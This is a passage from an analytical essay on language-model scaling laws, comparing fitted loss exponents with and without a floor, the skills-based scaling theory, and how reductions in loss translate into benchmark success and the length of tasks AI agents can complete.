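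Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, but they fitted it without a floor, so it only roughly approximates α. With that value, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills, while its reducible loss falls by about 16% (1 − 10^−0.076). The following figures apply the formula to an arbitrary starting point of 1,000 skills.

| Skills learned | New skills | Predictions that need a missing skill | Uses of each new skill per million predictions |
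|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | | 57% | |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 48% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 40% | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 34% | 0.071 |

Each row adds ten times as many new skills as the row before, but each new skill is about a twelfth as common, so the larger batch reduces the loss slightly less. Returns per tenfold increase therefore grow when measured by the number of skills, but shrink when skills are weighted by how often they are needed in text. They are constant only when measured by the logarithm of the number of skills.

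These figures are for ten times the parameters. Ten times the compute yields less, because a larger model also needs more text. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. Under that assumption, the number of skills grows as the amount of text to the power 1/(1+α), so ten times the text allows about 8.5 times as many skills. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in compute evenly between parameters and text, each grows 3.2-fold, and the model learns only about three times as many skills.

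### The evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. A small neural network received a label for the subtask and a string of 100 random bits, and had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α at 0.4. With larger networks or more data, the average loss fell along a smooth power law. But on each subtask, networks went from failing to succeeding at a certain size, and they mastered the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

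The mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure. To find out whether ordinary text has that structure, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia language models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They left out the largest model because it didn't fit the curve. The other six gave an exponent of 0.083 for parameters, close to the 0.076 reported in 2020.

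On some individual tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on one skill. On most, it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but a gradual process with no separate skills could also explain it. The sudden drops might be noise, since the researchers didn't have several training runs at each size to compare.

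Michaud and colleagues then tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many of the groups made sense. One contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence. The theory predicts that the groups' sizes fall off as a power of their rank, with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and they found the rough agreement encouraging.

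This is a weak test. The scaling exponent corresponds to the amount by which the slope exceeds 1, which is 0.08 in the prediction and 0.24 in the measurement. The uncertainty of 0.2 is more than twice the predicted 0.08, so the result is compatible with almost any small exponent.

The 2020 measurements also conflict with the theory. If α is the exponent for parameters, the theory predicts an exponent for text of α/(1+α), which is always smaller. With 0.076 for parameters, the exponent for text should be about 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095.

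Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. They also acknowledge that they treat skills as independent, though some may build on others, and that they don't account for larger networks learning more from the same text.

A more recent theory keeps the mechanism but allows skills to grow more slowly than model size. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier between the patterns a model has learned and the rarer ones it hasn't. More resources push the frontier outward, and the scarcest resource determines how far. The paper assumes that the number of learned patterns grows as N^γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is at most 1, because real networks may waste some capacity. The exponent for parameters is then γ multiplied by a number that describes how quickly patterns become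 rarer.

This makes it hard to infer the number of new skills from a loss curve. An exponent of 0.076 could come from a network with γ equal to 1, which learns ten times as many patterns when it has ten times the parameters. It could also come from a network with γ equal to 0.5, which learns only 3.2 times as many, if the patterns in its training data thin out twice as fast. Zou and colleagues derive this from assumptions, including that patterns are independent, so their work isn't evidence that text really consists of separate skills. It does show that learning ten times as many skills is the most favourable case.

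### Whether rare skills matter less

On this theory, the skills that a larger model adds are the ones needed least often in text. *Meek Models* treats this as a reason to expect convergence, since a developer on a fixed budget will eventually be able to train a model that has all the common skills. In the table, going from 1,000 skills to 10,000 reduces how often a model lacks a skill it needs by 9 percentage points, while going from 100,000 to a million reduces it by 6. But the second increase adds 900,000 skills, compared with 9,000 for the first. Loss can therefore converge while the difference in the number of skills keeps growing.

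How much that difference matters depends on what the rare skills are. Their frequency in web text reflects what people happened to write about, which is a poor guide to what someone using the model will need. Michaud and colleagues point out that predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists requires a lot of physics knowledge. Such conversations make up a tiny part of the web, but a model that could contribute to one would be useful. The postcode of a small village is also rare, but hardly anyone needs it. The theory ranks both kinds of knowledge by frequency alone, so it can't show whether most of the next 900,000 skills will be useful.

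Developers can add training examples of skills that are rare in ordinary text. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, it will then learn that skill sooner, so a developer who wants a model to know physics can train it on more physics. This weakens the case for convergence, because valuable skills needn't stay rare in the training data. It also weakens the case for scale, because a developer with a small budget can do the same and get the skills it wants without a tenfold increase in compute.

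Amodei's view of training only partly fits either side. He told Patel that reinforcement learning aims to train a model on enough different tasks that it generalizes to new ones, not to teach it every possible skill. He had seen this happen in early language models, which could do a rough linear regression on a list of house prices without having been trained on that exact problem. If a model can work out a rare skill from common ones, skills are not independent, and a count based on their separate frequencies would underestimate what a larger model can do. Michaud and colleagues suggest that skills may form a hierarchy, which would allow for something like this, but their formula doesn't include it.

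## Is the exponent really 0.05?

Both sides of the argument have mostly accepted the exponent of 0.05, which Kaplan and colleagues got from a formula without a floor. In that formula, a big enough model could remove all of the loss. They saw no sign that their models were approaching a floor, so they left it out and assumed it was far below any loss they had measured. With a floor in the formula, the exponent for the reducible loss can be three times as large.

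### The Chinchilla law

The best-known law with a floor comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor. The second term is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of text. DeepMind's researchers fitted all five constants to the final losses of their training runs. They got a floor of 1.69 nats, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text.

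Compute doesn't appear in this law, but it sets the trade-off between the other two quantities. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees less text. The best split is the one where shifting a little compute from parameters to text, or back, makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink at the same rate. To divide the reducible loss by k, a developer needs k^(1/α) times the parameters and k^(1/β) times the text. Compute has to grow by the product of the two, which is k^(1/α + 1/β). Turning this around gives the law for compute:

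L − E ∝ C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β) = 0.154

Halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times the parameters and 12 times the text, or about 90 times the compute. A tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. Under the 2020 law, halving the loss takes a million times the compute, and a tenfold increase removes 11%. These figures don't contradict the others, because they describe the total loss.

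*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original Chinchilla paper's charts and found mistakes in its fitted scaling law. The law matched the data badly and disagreed with the original paper's two other methods. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the law's constants too coarsely.

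The corrected exponents are somewhat larger. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the same formula to the reconstructed data and got 0.347 for parameters and 0.367 for text, with a floor of 1.82 nats. These values give a compute exponent of 0.178, so ten times as much compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute. Fitting a small neural network instead of the formula gave 0.16. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used DeepMind's runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and its constants imply an exponent of 0.176 and a floor of 1.87.

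### How one curve gives two exponents

The table below uses the compact version of the Chinchilla law from *Meek Models*, L = 1070 C^−0.155 + 1.7. The apparent exponent is what a researcher would get by comparing the total losses in a row and the row above it, ignoring the floor. The last column gives the loss that the 2020 law predicts for the same compute.

| Compute (operations) | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Share of total loss removed | Apparent exponent | Total loss, 2020 law (nats) |
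|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.21 | 2.91 | | | 2.96 |
| 10^20 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 12.5% | 0.058 | 2.64 |
| 10^21 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 10.0% | 0.046 | 2.35 |
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 2.12 | 7.8% | 0.035 | 2.10 |
| 10^23 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 5.9% | 0.026 | 1.87 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 4.4% | 0.020 | 1.66 |
| 10^25 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 3.2% | 0.014 | 1.48 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 2.3% | 0.010 | 1.32 |

The reducible loss falls by 30% in every row, but the apparent exponent drops from 0.058 to 0.010. At any point on the curve, the apparent exponent is 0.155 multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible. That share falls from 42% at 10^19 operations to less than 6% at 10^26.

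Between 10^19 and 10^21 operations, the apparent exponent averages 0.052. The largest runs in the 2020 experiments were near the top of this range, so a researcher who fitted a law without a floor to this range would report about 0.05, even if the true exponent for the reducible loss were 0.155. The 2020 and Chinchilla laws also predict similar losses up to 10^22 operations, partly by luck, since they describe different collections of text. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 forum post, plotted both laws and noted that they diverge after this similarity. By 10^24 operations, the 2020 law predicts a loss below the Chinchilla floor.

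Ord claims that the Chinchilla law implies even poorer returns than the 2020 law. This table shows that he is right about total loss for large models. Under the 2020 law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10.9%. Under the Chinchilla law, the cut is down to 10.0% by 10^21 operations and only 2.3% by 10^26.

But Ord measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, which counts the unpredictability of text as the model's error. By that measure, a perfect predictor would be only 1.7 times as accurate as the model in the first row. His claim is wrong for reducible loss, since each tenfold increase in compute removes a much larger share of it under the Chinchilla law. That law's exponent is larger because it applies only to the reducible loss, which is smaller than the total. Between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, the Chinchilla law still predicts a smaller drop in loss than the 2020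 law does, 0.06 nats compared with 0.18.

### Published exponents with and without a floor

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper on training methods, surveys compute exponents from ten other studies. Most of the exponents from fits without a floor are between 0.048 and 0.056, even though the studies used different text and counted compute in different ways. One of these is 0.048, from a fit by the Chinese company DeepSeek that reached about 4 × 10^23 operations. For several studies, the survey had to use data read off published charts.

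Exponents with a floor vary much more. The table below compares four sets of training runs that have been fitted both ways.

| Training runs | Exponent without a floor | Exponent with a floor | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (original fit) | 0.05 | 0.154 | 30% | 90 times |
| GPT-4 and smaller OpenAI models | 0.067 | 0.120 | 24% | 320 times |
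| *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) | 0.050 | about 0.1 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* | 0.044 | 0.065 | 14% | 43,000 times |

The GPT-4 runs give the strongest evidence that the formula needs a floor. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It didn't publish the constants, so the survey uses points extracted from OpenAI's chart, which covers about ten orders of magnitude. A law without a floor explained 96% of the variation in those points, and one with a floor explained 99.99%. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, so the exponent may not apply to ordinary text.

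*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* examined whether flaws in the 2020 experiments had distorted the result. Two training settings made small models' losses higher than necessary, and the experiments undercounted training compute by leaving out the model's final layer. These errors almost cancelled out in the curve of loss against compute, so they don't explain the exponent of 0.05. The corrected curve still bent as the Chinchilla law predicts, and fitting it with a floor on the loss gave an exponent of about 0.1.

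Barkeshli and colleagues found a similar effect for the number of parameters. They reanalysed the six Pythia models from which Michaud and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 0.083 without a floor. Adding a floor nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error almost tenfold. But six models are few for fitting three constants, and an extra constant can't make the fit worse. All six models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the floor includes any loss caused by limited text.

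### Nobody has observed the floor

No model has reached the floor, so researchers have to infer it from how much the curve bends, and the estimate is very uncertain. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fitted its own runs several times with different upper limits on the floor. The fit with the lowest limit had a floor of 0.013 nats and an exponent of 0.048. The fit with the highest had a floor of 1.05 nats and an exponent of 0.074.

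Both formulas give a loss of 2.58 nats at 3.6 × 10^20 operations, which is within the range of the experiments. With ten times as much compute, the first gives 2.31 and the second 2.34. They differ clearly only at much larger scales, such as 3.6 × 10^24 operations, where the first gives 1.66 and the second 1.82. The largest run in the study used about 10^21 operations, which was too few to distinguish the formulas well. GPT-4 used over ten thousand times as many.

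The Chinchilla data leave a similar uncertainty, because the original fit puts the floor at 1.69 nats and the refit puts it at 1.82. The 0.13-nat difference is larger than the reducible loss of 0.10 nats that the earlier table gives for 10^26 operations. A model trained with that much compute might have very little reducible loss left, or more than twice the table's figure.

A fitted floor depends on the kind of model as well as the text. In experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues with very small networks, the floor was about 3.18 nats with a context of 50 tokens and 2.80 with a context of 100, though some other settings also changed. The largest models in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, which had a context of 2,048 tokens, reached a loss of about 2.5 nats on similar web text. So a floor estimated from one kind of model may only be the limit for that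 kind.

GPT-3 is the best evidence that the true floor is lower than 1.7 nats. Its runs stayed close to a straight line up to about 3 × 10^23 operations, where the Chinchilla law predicts an apparent exponent of only about 0.02. OpenAI's fit to those runs gives a loss of 1.73 nats for the largest, while the formula from *Meek Models* gives 1.94. The two formulas are based on different text, so this gap doesn't refute the Chinchilla law, but it does mean the law's floor may not apply to other text.

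### A second slope instead of a floor

The bend in the curve could also come from a change of slope. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the researchers fitted a law with two power-law terms and a floor of only about 0.1 nats. The text of the paper gives an exponent of 0.115 for the steep term, which matters most in small models, and 0.032 for the slow one, which dominates in large models. (The tables give slightly different values.)

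If this is right, there is plenty of loss left to remove, but removing it will take even more compute than the 2020 law implies. At an exponent of 0.032, a tenfold increase in compute removes 7% of the slow term, and halving that term takes about 2.5 billion times the compute. The researchers suggest that the familiar 0.05 may be an average of the two slopes.

The evidence for a second slope depends on how compute is counted. If the count includes the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, a law with two slopes fits clearly better than a single power law with a floor. If the count leaves those layers out, as in the 2020 experiments, both laws explain 99.98% of the variation, so the second slope does not improve the fit.

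Other papers also give reasons to be careful about extrapolating. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reviewed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on a separate family of models, Farseer, and found errors about three times as large for runs far outside the fitted range as for runs within it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's advice on dividing a budget between parameters and text holds up well. These two results are compatible because that advice doesn't depend on knowing the floor.

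### Kaplan's own guess at the floor

Kaplan and colleagues had already guessed where the curve might level off, in a section of their 2020 paper called "Contradictions and a Conjecture". Their laws for compute and for text contradict each other. Their recipe increased the amount of text roughly as compute to the power 0.26. They also found that when text is the limiting factor, the loss falls as the amount of text to the power −0.095. The lowest loss the text allows therefore falls roughly as compute to the power −0.03, which is slower than the compute law predicts.

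The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days, where a model with a trillion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, would reach a loss of 1.7 nats. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that by this point a model would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the floor.

The 2020 paper's estimate is almost the same as Chinchilla's 1.69, but probably by coincidence. The curves cross where they do because the 2020 recipe used so little text. If text instead grew as the square root of compute, as later work recommends, the lowest loss that much text allows would fall as compute to the power −0.048. Loss falls only slightly faster under the compute law, so the curves would cross at much higher compute.

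In the same section, they suggest measuring a model by its distance from the noise floor, which is the quantity that the larger exponents in later work apply to. So the paper that reported the 0.050 figure also gives a reason not to judge returns by that figure alone.

### Is there one true exponent?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents follow from how language models work, whatever text they learn from. They trace the loss above the floor to three sources:

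- Training slows down because of softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. This part of the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3.
- Models represent more features than they have dimensions for, so the features interfere with one another. This part falls in inverse proportion to the model's width.
- Layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, so the last part falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

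The number of parameters grows as the number of layers times the square of the width. In a well-proportioned model, the last two parts therefore fall as the number of parameters to the power −1/3. The amount of text grows roughly in step with training time, so the exponent for text is also 1/3. The Chinchilla formula then gives an exponent of 1/6, or about 0.167, for compute. At this rate, a tenfold increase in compute removes 32% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 64 times the compute.

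Liu and Gore found that these exponents matched both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data well. The Chinchilla match adds little, since other researchers had already estimated values between 0.154 and 0.178 from the same runs, but Farseer is an independent check. In their main fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and left out some runs with too little training. They call the idea a hypothesis that needs more verification.

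Other experiments suggest that the exponents do depend on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer networks on artificial text of varying complexity. When each token depended only on the one before it, the exponent for parameters was 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer language model and to 0.50 for text from a two-layer model. On real text, it was about 0.35 or about 0.5, depending on the network's setup. Liu and Gore could reply that these networks were tiny and that their theory covers only large, well-trained models.

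### The range that the evidence supports

For total loss, 0.05 is a good summary of the published values, which range from about 0.044 to 0.067. It is the average slope over the range of the experiments, so it is safer for comparing past models than for predicting much larger ones. If the lowest achievable loss on text is anywhere near current losses, the apparent exponent must already be falling.

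Fits with a single power law and a floor support an exponent between about 0.065 and 0.18 for reducible loss. With exponents in this range, a tenfold increase in compute would remove between 14% and 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss would take between 50 and 43,000 times the compute. The values above 0.15 come mostly from DeepMind's runs, so the papers reporting them are not fully independent evidence. An exponent of 0.05, which implies that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, is outside this range and applies only if the floor is close to zero.

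These exponents can't be compared without their floors, because each exponent applies only to the loss above its floor. In two fits that gave the same loss of 2.58 nats, the exponent of 0.074 applied to 59% of the loss, and the exponent of 0.048 applied to almost all of it. Their predictions differed by only 0.03 nats after one more tenfold increase in compute, but by 0.16 nats after four such increases.

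## How should a fall in loss be converted into capability?

Even an exact exponent would predict only loss in nats. Judging returns also requires a scale that converts loss into something a user would notice, and the choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. This is the third position in the debate, and Fogelson and colleagues make it precise by showing that two developers on the same scaling law can converge on one metric while moving ever further apart on another.

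Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each batch. No agent can score above 100%, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest possible job at a tolerable risk of failure. Jobs can always get longer, so the expensive model keeps its advantage.

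### When the gap between spenders closes

The set-up is the one in *Meek Models*, by Gundlach and colleagues. After t years, the developer on a fixed budget (the small spender) has a^t C₀ of effective compute and the big spender has b^t C₀, where b > a > 1. A metric, P, is any smooth function of compute that never falls as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call it "meek" if the gap

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀)

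shrinks to zero for every choice of growth rates and starting compute, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

Their first theorem is that every metric with a ceiling is meek. As compute grows without limit, the score approaches a maximum. The small spender's compute also grows without limit, so its score approaches the same maximum, only later, and the gap between the two scores shrinks toward zero. The proof doesn't depend on the exponent or on what the metric measures, so it applies to percentage scores on any benchmark and to loss, which can't fall below its floor.

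The second theorem deals with metrics that have no ceiling. For these, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) divided by log log C shrinks to zero. The reason becomes clear after taking logarithms of the two compute budgets:

log(b^t C₀) = t log b + log C₀

log(a^t C₀) = t log a + log C₀

These two quantities move apart, but their ratio settles at log b / log a. A second logarithm turns a fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so

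log log(b^t C₀) − log log(a^t C₀) → log(log b / log a)

A metric that grows like log log C therefore leaves a constant gap. With the growth rates of 3.9 and 14 in *Meek Models*, that gap is 0.66. The gap closes if a metric grows more slowly than log log C, but not if it grows faster.

Hardly any useful metric without a ceiling grows as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute is squared, say from 10^13 operations to 10^26. Log-linear returns are far above this boundary. On a scale linear in log C, the big spender's lead would widen each year by 0.55 times the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

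The second theorem also requires that the metric's growth, measured against log log C, eventually either only speeds up or only slows down. This rules out metrics that stay flat for long periods between jumps. On such a metric, the big spender would open a new gap at every jump, however rare the jumps were. The condition is restrictive if important abilities arrive suddenly.

However, a third theorem shows that the same metrics are meek even if both budgets grow only as powers of time rather than exponentially, though convergence then takes longer.

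Fogelson and colleagues use a stylised trend in time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. The big spender's horizon doubles every seven months, and the small spender follows the same curve at 55% of the speed. Their constants imply that five years after the two start level, the big spender succeeds at 96% of one-hour tasks and the small spender at 69%, with time horizons of 38 hours and 2.6 hours. After ten years, the gap in success on one-hour tasks is less than three percentage points, but the horizons are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours.

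The theorems describe the distant future, and a gap that must eventually close can widen for years first. They also don't cover contests in which only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring model, a lead of a hundredth of a point is enough to win it. "Mighty" means only that the gap never closes, so a mighty metric can still improve very little with each tenfold increase in compute.

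### One fall in loss on several scales

Suppose the loss falls from 6 nats to 3, roughly the range of the 2020 experiments. Ord's measure of accuracy, the reciprocal of the loss, doubles. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, drops from 403 to 20. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If the loss has no floor, the chance of producing a particular three-token answer rises from about 1 in 66 million to 1 in 8,100.

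So the same fall in loss is a twofold, twentyfold or 8,100-fold improvement, depending on the measure, and a longer answer would give a still larger multiple. A model can improve by a large multiple and still not be useful as an assistant, for example if it gets a three-token answer right only once in 8,100 attempts.

The last conversion follows from the definition of loss. A model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−L, so its chance of getting T tokens right in a row is

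(e^−L)^T = e^−LT

Fogelson and colleagues take L to be the reducible loss, because failing to guess an unpredictable word isn't a mistake. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the same curve in terms of the number of parameters. It assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than any other, that a good enough model could predict every token of that answer, and that the loss on each token falls at the same rate.

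The table below applies this formula to the law from *Meek Models*, which has an exponent of 0.155. The last column gives the average number of tokens an ideal judge would need to tell the model's writing from human writing with a 10% chance of error.

| Compute (operations) | Reducible loss (nats) | Success on a 10-token answer | Length at 50% success (tokens) | Tokens to tell model from human |
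|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.59 | 0.3% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 1.6% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 10^23 | 0.29 | 5.4% | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 13% | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 10^25 | 0.14 | 24% | 4.9 | 12 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 37% | 6.9 | 18 |

The loss falls by less with each step, from 0.18 nats in the first to 0.04 in the last, while the gain in success on 10-token answers grows from about 1 percentage point to 13. The gains in success would start to shrink soon after the last row, because the curve is S-shaped and steepest at a success rate of 37%. Fogelson and colleagues think this explains why benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

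Near the top of that curve, the error rate is roughly L × T, so it falls in proportion to the loss. Engineers often count reliability in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.155 of a nine, whatever the starting point, so the return is log-linear. Some buyers do care about nines, and the metric has no ceiling, but each additional nine takes about six and a half tenfold increases in compute.

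The last column uses a method from *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), which is also the basis for the ideal observer in *Meek Models*. Each token gives the observer, on average, evidence equal to the gap in loss. The observer stops after collecting a fixed amount of evidence, so the number of tokens needed is proportional to one over the gap. When a model is compared with human writing, the gap is the model's reducible loss.

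Barnett and Besiroglu guessed that a human expert would need between 10 and 290 times as much text as the ideal judge, and that a model with transformative effects would have to pass as human for between 3,000 and 140,000 tokens (15th to 85th percentile in both cases). Under the *Meek Models* law, the most favourable pairing of these values requires about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is less than GPT-4 used, and the least favourable requires about 10^45. Both calculations use the same exponent, so the difference of twenty orders of magnitude comes entirely from how loss is converted into capability.

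Barnett and Besiroglu said the method gives an upper limit on the compute needed, since a model can be excellent at Go without playing like a human. The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Gundlach and colleagues note that a judge who tested specialised knowledge would need fewer tokens than one who read a random sample.

### How much longer tasks get

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the length of task a model can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its accuracy on short questions. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, then H steps succeed with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate q gives

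H = ln(q) / ln(p) ≈ −ln(q) / error

where the error is 1 − p. At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete 693.

Small gains in accuracy can therefore sustain rapid growth in the length of task a model can complete. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, a model needs a per-step accuracy of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, respectively. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the one before, so progress would appear to slow on a benchmark of single questions, even though the task length doubles each time.

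This is a good argument against judging progress by short benchmarks, but a weaker one for scaling up compute, because the formula takes the error as given and leaves out the compute needed to reduce it. If error is proportional to reducible loss, doubling the task length takes as much compute as halving that loss. Length then grows as compute to the power a, where a is the scaling-law exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute makes tasks only 1.12 times as long, and with 0.155 it makes them 1.43 times as long.

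Under these assumptions, task length is a constant divided by the reducible loss. This is close to Ord's original measure of accuracy, but with the irreducible loss subtracted from the total. Switching to task length removes the ceiling on capability and keeps the bigger spender ahead, but the compute required still grows as the 20th power of the capability gained.

The predicted growth in task length is also too slow. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in *Meek Models*, the length of tasks models can complete should double about every 20 months with an exponent of 0.155, and about every five years with 0.05. But the research organisation METR, whose results Sinha and colleagues cite, found in early 2025 that this length was doubling every seven months for the best models. So errors on tasks must be falling faster than loss, or something other than loss must be allowing models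 to complete longer tasks.

### An experiment with a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that even small models should find easy. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so nearly all its failures would be failures of execution.

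The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3 32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

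Nearly all the models could do a single step, but larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones. The gains from size didn't seem to diminish. The researchers had at most four sizes from any one family, so they chose not to fit a scaling law. The experiment supports the idea that larger models can complete longer tasks, but it doesn't show how much longer those tasks would be with ten times the compute.

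The errors also became more frequent as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of constant accuracy. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, probably because the text had become long. With more errors in the record, accuracy fell further. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a series of mistakes with another.

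Increasing model size only partly fixed this problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of their earlier answers was error-free, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not get worse, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

A second test measured the longest list of words that each model could add up in a single turn and get right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four words without writing out its reasoning, but R1, the version trained to reason, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

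The constant-error formula implies that GPT-5 made one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900. Few benchmarks could detect the difference between their per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%, yet GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long. If the error had fallen only through lower loss, with an exponent of 0.155, GPT-5 would have needed about 34,000 times the compute. It isn't believable that rival models from the same year differed that much in compute. Like the jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, this suggests that training in reasoning caused most of the improvement.

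Adding up numbers is an artificial task that a short program would do perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where there are many more possible actions and a model can often undo a mistake.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reached a similar formula starting from results on realistic tasks. METR had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and recorded how long each took a skilled human. Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life.

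This explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that an agent's horizon at 80% success should be 0.32 times its horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

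A constant failure rate didn't fit humans as well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them 25% at three hours and 0.4% at twelve. (The essay gives 6.25% at twelve hours, which doesn't follow from its squaring rule.) They actually succeeded at more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though combining results from people of different abilities could also produce this pattern.

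In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can change during a task:

success = e^−(t/τ)^k

Here t is the task's length in human time and τ is a constant for each agent. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Better models had lower failure rates overall, but k had no clear relationship with model size.

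Ord accepted the correction within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that he was convinced because every model's k was significantly below 1. He put the typical value at about 0.6. At that value, doubling the length of a task that an agent completes half the time reduces its success rate to 35%, instead of the 25% expected when k is 1, so long tasks look more feasible than before.

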